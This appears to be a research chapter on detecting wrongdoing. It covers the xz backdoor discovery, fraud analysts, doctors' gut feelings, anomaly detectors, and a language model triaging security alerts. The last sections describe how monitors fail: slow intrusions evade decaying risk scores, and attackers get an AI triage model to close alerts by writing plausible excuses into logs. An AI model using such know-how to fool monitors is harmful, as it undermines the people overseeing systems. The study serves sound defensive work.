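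Andres Freund was measuring small differences in database speed and wanted the machine to be otherwise idle. He saw SSH processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts behind them failed immediately. People soon said that he had noticed slow logins, and he corrected them the same day in a comment, andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*. Logins had slowed, but only slightly. His public warning, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, gives the time for a failed login as about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it.

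Freund noticed unexplained processor time, which mattered to him because he knew what the software should have been doing. He traced it to liblzma, XZ's compression library. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that an SSH login had no reason to compress anything. He also recognised names he had seen a few weeks earlier, when valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, reported an odd error during automated tests of PostgreSQL.

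Freund's investigation was much less direct than it sounds in summary. He stopped and restarted a couple of times, and wondered whether his measuring tool was at fault. When he tried to reproduce the problem with his own copy of XZ, he happened to download source code without the fault, because the attacker had put part of the backdoor only in the official release files. Even after he recognised an attack, he at first thought someone had tampered with the package made by Debian, a version of Linux, and only later traced the problem to XZ itself.

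In his warning, Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. His case limits the lesson of the phishing interviews, because he did not need a familiar kind of attack in mind to start looking. He started because he dislikes not understanding why a program is using processor time. He knew how the system normally behaved, and he kept investigating after the innocent explanations failed. A monitor might reach the same result in a similar way, but it would need to be free to run its own tests and have time to follow them up.

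Others besides Freund had seen clues. The day after the discovery, Mark W. (2024) pointed valgrind users to an existing bug report about the problem. Freund notes that the person who had submitted the malicious code was discussing "fixes" on several mailing lists. The apparent culprit was therefore offering an innocent explanation to anyone who noticed the errors.

### The misspelling in the Bangladesh Bank theft

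In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out nearly $1 billion of Bangladesh Bank's money. Five orders, worth $101 million, went through. One was for $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, and the thieves had written "fandation" instead of "foundation". Officials told Reuters that Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and that Bangladesh Bank then stopped it. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

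The anomaly was the misspelling, and the investigation was a question to the supposed sender, much like the analyst's phone call about the turf payment. It is less clear what knowledge led from the misspelling to the question. Someone who knew about payment fraud might have seen a crude spelling mistake in a $20 million order as a sign of theft. But a clerk who wasn't thinking of fraud might also have asked, because a payment with the wrong name on it can go astray. The question would have exposed the theft either way, so the outcome does not show that anybody at Deutsche Bank was suspicious.

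Reuters later reported that chance had helped with the other orders too. The address of the Philippine bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led the New York Fed to examine the orders more closely. A rule written for a different purpose may therefore have saved more of the money than anyone's suspicion did.

### What the accounts leave out

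Both cases are well known because someone caught at least part of the crime. Podcasts don't feature engineers who spend three days investigating a strange processor reading and find only a badly configured program. The research has a similar bias. Wash asked his experts for examples of successes, and Wash and colleagues had to leave out 315 otherwise eligible people who did not report remembering a suspicious email. Such evidence can describe the steps that lead to a correct suspicion, but it can't show that they differ from the steps that lead to a mistaken one.

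Memory is also unreliable, even over a few days. In Nthala and Wash's experiment, the logs showed that 16 people had tried to log in on the fake page, but only six remembered the page when interviewed. One man forgot within moments that he had logged in. Nthala and Wash think that people forget routine actions because these play no part in making sense of the email. If so, people may remember what seemed odd more reliably than what they did, but the experiment could not check this because it had no record of their thoughts.

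People may also unintentionally tidy up their reasons afterwards. In his comment on the day of the discovery, Freund wrote that he became suspicious and then recalled the valgrind error. Ten days later, on Oxide and Friends, he said he was not sure he would have investigated without the earlier symptoms. Both statements could be true, but the memory plays a different role in each. The problem is harder for doctors explaining an alarm they felt before they started reasoning. They may name the cues that should have alarmed them instead of the ones that did.

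The largest gap is that nobody counted the false alarms. In the survey by Wash and colleagues, 78% of respondents had decided that their email was unsafe and 2% that it was safe. They rated their confidence at 8.9 out of 10 on average, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and the researchers had no way to check who was right. One respondent received an emailed fraud alert with an unfamiliar phone number, called it, and refused to answer the questions they were asked. They then called the company on a number they already knew and learned that the alert was genuine. If they had deleted the email instead, they would probably have remembered it as a scam they had avoided.

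A doctor in one of the focus groups run by Stolper and colleagues described a patient with a tight chest and almost nothing else to suggest heart trouble. The doctor distrusted the situation anyway, and the patient turned out to have had a heart attack. After that, the doctor said, it wouldn't matter if the next four patients referred to hospital had nothing wrong with them. Finding one heart attack in every five referrals might be an excellent result, given the harm a missed one can do, but nobody had measured the actual rate, and one in five was only what the doctor considered acceptable.

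The same uncertainty applies to Mark W.'s advice after the XZ case, which was to always investigate valgrind's memory errors. Suppose, to use invented figures, that explaining one such error takes an engineer two days and costs $1,500, and that catching a backdoor like this one averts a loss of $300 million. A check is worthwhile when P is greater than c / L, so investigating would pay if more than one error in 200,000 led to a backdoor. One did in the XZ case, but we don't know how many more errors engineers would have to investigate to find another backdoor.

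## How often human suspicion is right: fraud analysts and doctors

Researchers have counted both the correct suspicions and the false alarms of fraud analysts who review online orders and doctors who feel that something is wrong with a patient.

### Fraud analysts and uncertain orders

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's software scores each order's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. It approves orders below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the orders in between, whose scores are least conclusive, plus a few that the retailer picks by its own rules. They see the items, the addresses, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve an order,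 decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

About 15% of the orders under review were fraudulent, and the researchers kept that rate in the experiment. The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each of seven conditions. When they saw only the order details, they caught 48.6% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 18.7% of the innocent orders. When they also saw the software's score, they caught 49.3% and wrongly flagged 12%.

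The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the flag carried no information. When analysts saw only the order details, the ratio was 48.6/18.7, or 2.6. The odds of fraud before review were 15 to 85, or 0.18, so a flag raised them to 0.46, a probability of about 31%. When analysts also saw the score, the ratio was 4.1 and the probability 42%. The ratio doesn't depend on the base rate the way precision does, so it allows a rough comparison between studies with very different mixes of cases.

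These figures, including the seemingly poor ratio of 2.6, probably understate how well the analysts would do on all the retailer's orders. The software had already removed the easy cases, such as frauds blatant enough for an analyst to recognise at a glance.

Five hundred orders contain only about 75 frauds, so each detection rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The evidence for the fall in false positives is stronger, since the rise in accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% was statistically significant. But the analysts always worked without the score before working with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

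The analysts were also faster with the score, averaging 51 seconds per order instead of 79. These times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated order. They escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating less.

Escalating an order is closer to suspicion than declining it, because the analyst is asking for further review. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst would always decide correctly, so their results show how often analysts were right to decline an order, but not to escalate one.

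In three further conditions, the analysts also saw an explanation that listed the six features of the order that had most influenced the score. Two more conditions used sham explanations, which listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. No explanation, real or sham, significantly improved the decisions, and two of the three real kinds slowed the analysts down. But the analysts did become more confident, feeling sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with the real explanations.

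### Counting the errors in dollars

With 15% of orders fraudulent, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues relied on percent dollar regret instead of accuracy. This is the money lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what the retailer would earn if every decision were right.

If an analyst approves an innocent $100 order, the retailer earns $100 now and, by the researchers' estimate, $300 from the customer's later purchases. If the analyst declines it, the researchers assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. They put the loss from approving a fraudulent $100 order at $300, which covers the goods, the card processor's charges, and the risk that lax checks will attract more fraud.

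With these weights, the score reduced regret only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score mainly led analysts to decline fewer innocent orders, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud, and they still missed half the fraud. If all orders were worth the same, missed fraud would account for about two-thirds of the regret without the score and three-quarters with it.

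On the same assumption, approving every order would produce a regret of about 13%, so the analysts saved the retailer money even though they were less accurate than approving everything would have been. The weights are partly guesswork, but the researchers tried a range of other weights and never found a significant difference in regret between conditions.

### The same analysts when half the orders were fraudulent

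The same three analysts had already taken part in an experiment with orders from the same retailer. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the score. It made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy from 62% to 51%, and adding explanations appeared to recover part of the loss. With the order details alone, the analysts caught 35.9% of the fraud with a false-positive rate of 15.7%, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. With the score, they caught 25% with a false-positive rate of 19.6%, a ratio of 1.3, little better than guessing.

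Jesus and colleagues didn't let the analysts escalate, and they picked the orders so that about half were fraudulent. That high fraud rate made the analysts' flags look much more reliable than they would be at work. About two-thirds of the orders they flagged from the details alone were fraudulent. At the real fraud rate of 15%, with the same error rates, only 29% of the flagged orders would be.

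The base rate may also have affected the analysts' behavior. They flagged about a quarter of the orders when half were fraudulent, and declined a similar share, 22%, in the later experiment, when 15% were fraudulent. They may have kept expecting the amount of fraud they were used to, and so let some of the extra fraud through. Amarasinghe and colleagues think such expectations could have worsened the earlier results. If so, a tester who adds extra wrongdoing to a sample can make people look less vigilant than they are.

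None of this fully explains why the score seemed to hurt in one experiment and help in the other. Chance may be part of the answer, because Jesus and colleagues used about 200 orders in each of the first two conditions, and neither the fall in detection nor the rise in false positives was statistically significant. The later experiment deserves more weight because it used more orders and the real base rate, but both depend on the same three people.

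### Doctors who feel that something is wrong

Studies of doctors are much larger. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed doctors' assessments of 3,890 children with acute illnesses in Flanders, Belgium, in 2004. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded whether the child's history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

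Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia. The doctors had reported a gut feeling about 120 children, including 13 of those 21. Gut feeling therefore had a detection rate of 62%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a likelihood ratio of 22.

The most relevant children are the 3,369 whose history and examination had suggested nothing serious, because a gut feeling about them went against the doctor's own assessment. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six, so acting on it might have caught two of the missed infections but also raised 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 25.5, but it rests on two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

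Only one in 23 of these alarms was correct. Van den Bruel and colleagues still recommend that doctors act on them by examining the child carefully, asking a more experienced colleague for advice, and telling the parents what to watch for. Most of these steps take little effort. Doctors did not always act on the feeling. They had it about four of the nine seriously ill children whom they did not refer to hospital at the first visit.

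Hospital doctors in Riga, Latvia, did less well. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The doctors' gut feeling detected 50% of the serious infections, with a false-positive rate of 16.4% and a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues point out that the doctors had usually never met the child before, so they couldn't tell what was unusual for that child. Qualified paediatricians had a ratio of 4.9 and trainees 2.4, but the sample is too small to be sure that the groups differ. Feeling reassured was more informative. The doctors felt reassured about 46 children, and 44 of those had no serious bacterial infection.

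*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) was the largest study and found the weakest signal. It followed 8,394 English children who had seen a general practitioner or nurse for a cough and a respiratory infection. The clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 20% of the children. Hospitals admitted 78 of the children for a respiratory infection within 30 days, and 30 of those 78 had given the clinician that feeling. This works out to a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

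A newer study covers adults and a wider range of illnesses. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish general practitioners about patients who came with a new complaint. The doctors felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations. Of the 1,385 patients followed up, 64 had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease within two months. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of those 64. The likelihood ratio was 2.9, meaning that alarm was 2.9 times as common for patients who received such a diagnosis as for those who did not.

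| Judgement | Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysts, details only (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | 15% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| Fraud analysts, with score (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | 15% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 4.1 |
| Fraud analysts, details only (Jesus and colleagues) | about 50% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| Fraud analysts, with score (Jesus and colleagues) | about 50% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 1.3 |
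| Belgian doctors, all children (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 0.5% | 61.9% | 2.8% | 22.4 |
| Belgian doctors, reassuring assessment (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 0.2% | 33.3% | 1.3% | 25.5 |
| Latvian hospital doctors (Urbane and colleagues) | 28% | 50.0% | 16.4% | 3.1 |
| English clinicians (Turnbull and colleagues) | 0.9% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 1.9 |
| Spanish doctors, adults (Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues) | 4.6% | 59.3% | 20.6% | 2.9 |

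### Why the Belgian result stands out

Apart from the Belgian results, all the likelihood ratios lie between 1 and 5. One likely reason the Belgian ratios are higher is that the doctors there reported a gut feeling about only 3% of the children, compared with 20% in England and 26% in Riga. A stricter threshold usually raises the likelihood ratio. It should also lower the detection rate, yet the Belgian doctors detected a larger share of the serious cases than the English clinicians.

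The studies also counted different outcomes. The Belgian researchers counted only confirmed serious infections, while Turnbull and colleagues counted any admission for a respiratory infection within 30 days. Some of those admitted children may not have become seriously ill until after the visit. Counting only admissions in the first week raises the English ratio to about 2.6.

Suspicion can also lead to its own confirmation, because doctors who feel alarmed order more tests and refer more patients, and so find more disease. In the Spanish study, 62% of patients had laboratory tests when the doctor felt alarmed, compared with 41% when the doctor felt reassured. The Belgian doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, which may have made a hospital admission more likely. Van den Bruel and colleagues reply that the feeling was just as informative among children whom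 doctors did not refer at first because their assessment was reassuring.

Ranking these studies by precision would put them in the wrong order. In Riga, 55% of the doctors' alarms were right. In Belgium, the figure was 4% for children whose assessment was reassuring, although the doctors' suspicion was far more informative there. Precision was higher in Riga because the doctors saw many more seriously ill children.

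Even the Belgian ratio would be far too low for spotting intruders in raw computer logs. If intruders are behind one session in 10,000, a hunch with a ratio of 25 raises the probability to about one in 400. The company that could handle 50 alerts a day, about 18% of them real, needed a ratio of more than 2,000. Human suspicion is therefore most useful after something else has ruled out most cases. Software did this for the fraud analysts, and families do it for doctors by deciding when an illness needs a visit.

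### What a machine could do with the same signs

A gut feeling may simply combine signs the doctor has already written down, in which case a machine given those signs could do without the feeling. Turnbull and colleagues tested this in children. Those who gave the clinician a gut feeling had about 2.5 times the odds of going to hospital. After the researchers adjusted for other recorded predictors, including age, vomiting, wheezing, and skin pulling in around the ribs with each breath, the odds ratio fell to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89), so the feeling added nothing they could detect.

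Turnbull and colleagues also found that a statistical model could predict the feeling quite well from the child's recorded symptoms and signs and the clinician's years of experience (area under the ROC curve 0.82). They suspect that some clinicians over-value the feeling, and that it often stands in for signs clinicians could assess directly.

The result doesn't rule out a real effect. The adjusted odds ratio for admission in the first week was 1.62, with an interval of 0.83 to 3.14. The situation most like the Belgian one, a gut feeling about a child who seemed only mildly ill, occurred with just 242 children, too few to show whether the feeling was informative.

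The Latvian results are consistent with the main English one. In 21 of the 23 cases where the doctor's alarm was correct, the doctor had also noted at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or rapid breathing. In Spain, by contrast, adjustment lowered the odds ratio only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.3. But Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had at least one symptom associated with cancer. Since 60% of the patients had such a symptom, this result is weak evidence on whether a full list of signs could replace the alarm. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled odds ratio of 4.2 and reported that doctors seldom suspected cancer in patients without symptoms.

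A feeling can be useful even if it only combines known signs. In *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain*, a systematic review, individual signs had little diagnostic value, and the clinician's overall diagnosis was the strongest warning. A rule that checks one sign at a time would miss most of what the doctor sees. This may be why Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020), who reviewed the organizational, environmental, professional, and child and family factors behind late hospital admission, want to require clinicians to pay attention to gut feeling. However, a statistical model can also combine signs.

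Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared fraud analysts directly with machines by giving simple models the same information that Amarasinghe's analysts had seen. They trained each model on 1,000 orders with known outcomes, then tested it on 500 orders that the analysts had also judged. With the order details and the score, the model's dollar regret was 9.7% and the analysts' was 9.2%. In the three conditions with real explanations, the models' regret was between 7% and 10% and the analysts' between 10% and 12%. The margins of error overlap, so neither the models nor the analysts were clearly better. The analysts had an advantage, because every order they escalated counted as a correct decision.

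The models and the analysts often disagreed about individual orders. When Martin and colleagues used the models' scores to predict which orders the analysts would call fraudulent, the area under the ROC curve was only about 0.7. People and models may each catch some frauds that the other misses, although the researchers did not test them together. They also did not hold out any type of fraud during training, so although the models matched the analysts, the study doesn't show whether they would recognise an unfamiliar type.

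The medical comparison also leaves out some human work. Before anyone could enter "crackles" on the English form, a clinician had to listen to the child's chest and recognise the sound. A machine that reads the completed form relies on what a trained person has already noticed. Bank payments and computer logs are different because software records most of the evidence without anyone having to interpret it first.

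Doctors may also respond to things that nobody records. In the Belgian study, recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings among children whose assessment was reassuring. The rest could reflect useful cues or differences in doctors' habits, but the group had only six serious infections, too few to tell which. One of the strongest influences was the parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. *Patients’ gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals’ decision making* cites a likelihood ratio of 14.4 for the parents' feeling as a sign of serious infection. In the Riga emergency department, where 65% of parents reported this feeling, the ratio was only 1.4.

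Turnbull and colleagues did not ask parents whether the illness seemed different. If the English clinicians had picked up useful information from the parents' worry, their gut feeling should have kept some of its value after adjustment, but it kept almost none. Either the clinicians did not pick up the information or it was of little use. Adding that question to the form would help to settle which, and would give a machine the same information.

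## Rules, anomaly detectors and a language model on the same simulated attacks

Martin and colleagues compared fraud analysts with models that had learned from orders already labelled fraudulent or innocent. Anomaly detectors don't need such labels, because they learn only what is usual.

### Measuring what is unusual

The simplest anomaly detector keeps a baseline for each person or device. Suppose an engineer opened 38, 45, 52, 41, 49, 36, 47, 44, 50 and 48 files on the last ten working days. The mean is 45, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily figures typically lie from the mean, is 5. On the eleventh day she opens 70. The detector subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score of (70 − 45)/5 = 5. If it raises an alert at any z-score above 3, it flags her. A colleague who averages 90 files a day with a standard deviation of 20 could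 open 70 without raising an alert. For information that isn't numerical, such as which laptop someone uses, a detector can keep a list of what it has seen and flag anything new.

How well an anomaly detector works depends heavily on what it compares traffic with. Suppose a network link carries 1 gigabyte every ten minutes, except during a nightly backup of three and a half hours, when it carries 30. Over the whole day the mean is about 5 gigabytes and the standard deviation about 10. If a thief pushes the traffic up to 8 gigabytes at midday, its z-score is 0.3, while the harmless backup's is 2.4. Comparing each hour with the same hour on other days would flag the theft and not the backup. Canale tested both kinds of baseline on simulated thefts of this sort, as part of a larger monitor. The baselines that ignored the hour found two of 14 thefts and raised ten false alerts, all on backups.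 The hourly baselines found seven thefts and raised no false alerts.

Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, can handle many quantities at once. Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed it in *Isolation Forest* (2008) as a way to measure directly how easily each record separates from the rest, without building a profile of normal behaviour. *RIFT* (2026) describes the steps. The program builds many trees, each from a random sample of the records. To grow a tree, it picks a random feature, such as files opened or bytes sent, then picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the group, and splits the group there. It splits each part the same way until every record is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A record's path length is the number of splits needed to reach it, averaged over all the trees.

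Unusual records have short paths. Suppose nine people opened between 40 and 50 files and a tenth opened 140. The first split falls at random between 40 and 140, so it has a 90% chance of landing above 50 and isolating the tenth person. Isolating someone in the middle of the other nine takes at least two splits, one on each side, and usually more. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) illustrates this with an ordinary point that takes twelve splits to isolate and an anomaly that takes four.

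The anomaly score is 2 to the power −h/c, where h is the record's path length and c is the average path length for a sample of that size. For 256 records c is about 10, so a path of four gives a score of 0.76 and a path of twelve gives 0.44. Canale's version raised an alert when an hour of activity scored higher than 99.5% of the hours in the training period. Even with no attacks and no change in normal activity, it would flag about one hour in 200.

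The method assumes that anomalies are few and different from normal data (Liu, 2017, *Anomaly detection using isolation*). A thousand nearly identical malicious records would cluster together and take many splits to separate. *Malicious Overtones* (2019), which uses the method to detect data theft, notes that building each tree from a small sample helps with this problem.

### Unusual but innocent

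A z-score of 5 does not distinguish an engineer copying designs for a competitor from one preparing for an audit, and a thief who keeps to the victim's habits may have an ordinary score.

More elaborate measures of unusualness do not necessarily help. Canale trained a neural network to predict which interactions were likely in a simulated company, such as a person opening a certain application, so that unlikely ones would stand out. When it ranked new interactions, the area under the ROC curve for identifying attackers' interactions was between 0.64 and 0.70. Counting how many connections each side already had gave between 0.90 and 0.94, because attackers connected to things few others used. The network did worse because staff often open an application for the first time for reasons that no record of past connections could predict, and attackers' new connections looked just as plausible.

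### Twenty-six kinds of attack

The simulated company has 200 staff with 343 devices, and 23 internal services running on 166 machines. It produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The 26 attack types fall into three families. Some misuse a person's account, such as when an account logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. Others involve services and machines, such as when a service sends far more data than usual to a new destination. The rest take place inside containers, which are the sealed compartments that services run in. For example, a program might try to break out of its container into the host machine.

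Canale also added innocent activity that resembles the attacks. An engineer who takes emergency access to fix an outage leaves much the same traces as an insider who takes it to read users' data. The main difference is that the outage has an incident report, which is in another log. Backups, launches of new services and newly installed software can also look like attacks.

The main comparison used ten simulated periods of 36 hours, each with about 52 attacks and 40 to 55 harmless events that resembled them. The detectors learned during the first 12 hours, and Canale scored them on the rest. To compare the detectors at the same false-positive limit, Canale sorted each one's alerts by score and counted the attacks found before false positives passed ten a day.

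| Detector | Attacks found at its own threshold | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Isolation Forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 63% | 11 | 63% |
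| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The sequence model flags an event if it is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two events. Fusion combines the signals from rules and baselines. "Tuned" means that the rules have added exceptions.

The baselines found more than half the attacks but gave few of their highest scores to attacks, so they did badly within the budget. Isolation Forest had the same problem and also found fewer attacks. Tuning improved the rules a lot, and the tuned rules did slightly better than fusion with untuned rules.

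Some detectors were better at catching particular attacks than their overall figures suggest. Signatures found 90% of the container attacks, because harmless programs in containers rarely do what those attacks do. The sequence model was almost the only detector to catch the impossible journey from Zurich to São Paulo. It has no information about time or distance, and reacted only to an odd order of events. But its 14,000 false alarms a day would make it useless on its own.

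### How weak signals add up

Fusion keeps a running risk score, r, for each person, device or service. When a new signal arrives with weight w, the score changes as follows:

r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If r and w were independent probabilities of an attack, (1 − r)(1 − w) would be the chance that neither the old evidence nor the new signal came from an attack. Subtracting this product from 1, a calculation engineers call a noisy-OR, gives the chance that at least one did.

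A signal weighs less if its rule fires often. In the version Canale recommends, w = s/(1 + f/10), where s is the signal's own score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.6 from a rule that fires five times a day has a weight of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The same signal would weigh only 0.1 if its rule fired 50 times a day.

Suppose an engineer's account connects from an unknown laptop, opens a production tool late at night and reads an unusual amount of data, all within a few minutes. If each signal has a weight of 0.4, the risk rises from 0 to 0.4, then to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and then to 1 − 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.78. Canale's system raises an alert at 0.7 if at least two different signals contributed, so the third signal triggers an alert, though none of the three would have done so alone. Three signals with a weight of 0.1 would raise the risk only to 0.27.

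Risk also halves every six hours. If the same three signals arrive six hours apart, the risk is 0.4 after the first, 0.52 after the second and 0.56 after the third, and no alert follows. An intruder could exploit this by working slowly. A longer half-life would make that harder, but when Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false positives rose from about ten a day to 120, because harmless anomalies accumulated faster than evidence of attacks.

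To test whether weak evidence adds up, Canale planted groups of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, on the same person or service. Signatures caught 25% of the groups and rarity-weighted fusion caught 70%, with 30 false positives a day. Baselines caught 87%, but with hundreds of false positives.

Most of fusion's advantage comes from discounting common signals. With the discount, fusion found 49% of attacks within the budget, compared with 10% using the plain noisy-OR. Adding up the scores found 2%.

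The formula assumes that signals are independent, but often they are not. An employee with a new laptop may set off one signal for an unknown device, another for an unfamiliar program and a third for a burst of downloads. An analyst would see that the new laptop is a harmless explanation for all three. Fusion cannot compare explanations, so it treats the signals as three separate reasons for concern.

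Discounting common signals can also hide attacks. In a separate test, fusion found 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs when the company installed no other new software. It found 5% when staff also installed 300 harmless new programs a day, because "never seen before" had become a common signal.

Graph fusion links people, devices, services and data that appear together in events, and passes on 40% of a signal's weight to whatever is linked to its source. For example, a signal with a weight of 0.5 on a login session adds a signal with a weight of 0.2 to a program the session touched. Items with very many links don't pass anything on, because otherwise nearly everything would become a little suspicious. The links raised the share of attacks found within the budget from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for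 attacks confined to one part.

The links create extra work, because a single attack raises alerts on everything it touches. Canale grouped the alerts on each person or machine over 24 hours into a case file, and graph fusion opened 4.3 files for every attack it detected. With graph fusion, a team that read only the ten highest-scored files a day would still find 46% of attacks, compared with 25% using tuned rules. Tuned fusion without links was no better than the rules on this measure, at 21%.

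### Rarity, variety and accumulation

Some security teams already use risk-based alerting, a method like fusion. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested the ideas behind it on eight sets of alerts from existing security software. One set came from a real company's servers during a staged attack, and the rest from test networks with simulated users. For each idea, they ranked the alerts and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

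Variety worked best, with an average score of 0.87. It ranks each alert by how many different rules had fired on the same machine, or for the same network address, within about an hour. Accumulation, which counts all alerts of any type within about a minute, scored 0.81. Ranking alerts by the severity level that the rule's author had assigned scored 0.72. Rarity scored at most 0.48, no better than chance, and looking for alerts that did not recur at regular intervals scored at most 0.57.

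It makes sense that variety works, because a faulty program usually triggers the same rule again and again, whereas an intruder has to take several different steps. Looking for variety uses a little general knowledge of how attacks work, without naming any particular attack. But the method can only reorder alerts that rules have already raised, so it misses any attack that triggers no rules.

Ranking alerts by rarity failed because a rare attack can produce very common alerts. In one set, 62% of alerts were false alarms about successful logins to an email server, spread over several days. Another 31% were real alerts about failed requests to a web server, which came in two short bursts during the attack. Within those bursts the real alerts were more common than the false ones, so ranking by rarity put them last. In another set, where the attack produced only 44 of 9,186 alerts, rarity measured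 over a day scored 0.99.

Canale's discount for common signals helped more than anything else, which seems to contradict this result, but Canale used rarity only to adjust the weight of signals that still had to add up. Uetz and colleagues first ranked alerts by rarity alone. They also counted how often each type of alert appeared around the time of the attack, so an attack that triggered the same rule a thousand times made its own alerts look common. When they combined all five ideas, with weights chosen on the other datasets, the average rose to 0.92. It was 0.93 without rarity and regularity, so those two added no clear benefit.

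In the set with 44 real alerts, analysts who could read only the top tenth of the combined ranking would see 43 of them, compared with about 29 if they ranked by severity alone. But they would have to read more than 900 alerts from less than four days, or about 240 a day. In a quieter set covering 27 days, the top tenth held 50 of the 51 real alerts and came to about seven alerts a day, which a small team could manage.

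To get the best results, the software also has to wait half an hour before ranking an event, so that it can count the alerts on either side of it in a one-hour window. Using only earlier alerts reduced the average from 0.92 to 0.75.

### Letting a language model close alerts

An analyst might recognise that a new laptop caused all three signals and dismiss them. A language model could in principle do the same, so Canale sent it the alerts from rarity-weighted fusion, along with background such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. Alerts that the model classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7 were closed.

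In a two-day simulation with 73 attacks, fusion detected 39 and raised about 33 false positives a day. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, cut the false positives to 2.7 a day but left 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) without any open alert. The stronger Gemini 4, running with little time to reason, cut them to 3.3 a day and left 12 attacks (31%) without one. Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but an analyst who would otherwise have read all the alerts would save time only by missing attacks that fusion had already detected.

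Neither model cited an event that was missing from the record, and when the alert concerned a real attack, more than half of the events they cited belonged to it. The models usually saw the right events but judged them innocent, as Alice did with the fake email from her IT department. The instructions may have contributed to these misjudgments, because they warned that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and gave examples, such as emergency access during an outage. Canale used the same instructions throughout, so the experiment can't show how much they mattered. Removing background information lowered the final detection rate with flash-lite from 30% to 21% without reducing false positives.

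Giving Gemini 4 tools to look up further events reduced lost attacks from 12 to 9, but let through 9.3 false positives a day. Canale also found that attackers could get more alerts closed by writing plausible excuses into the logs.

The alternative was a fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the fused risk was below 0.9. With flash-lite, this recovered six of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false positives a day.

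Canale then built a complete system in which tuned graph fusion supplied the alerts. The most severe or highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 reviewed the rest. Over three two-day simulations, graph fusion detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided. The other 25 also reached analysts after Gemini 4's review, which cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

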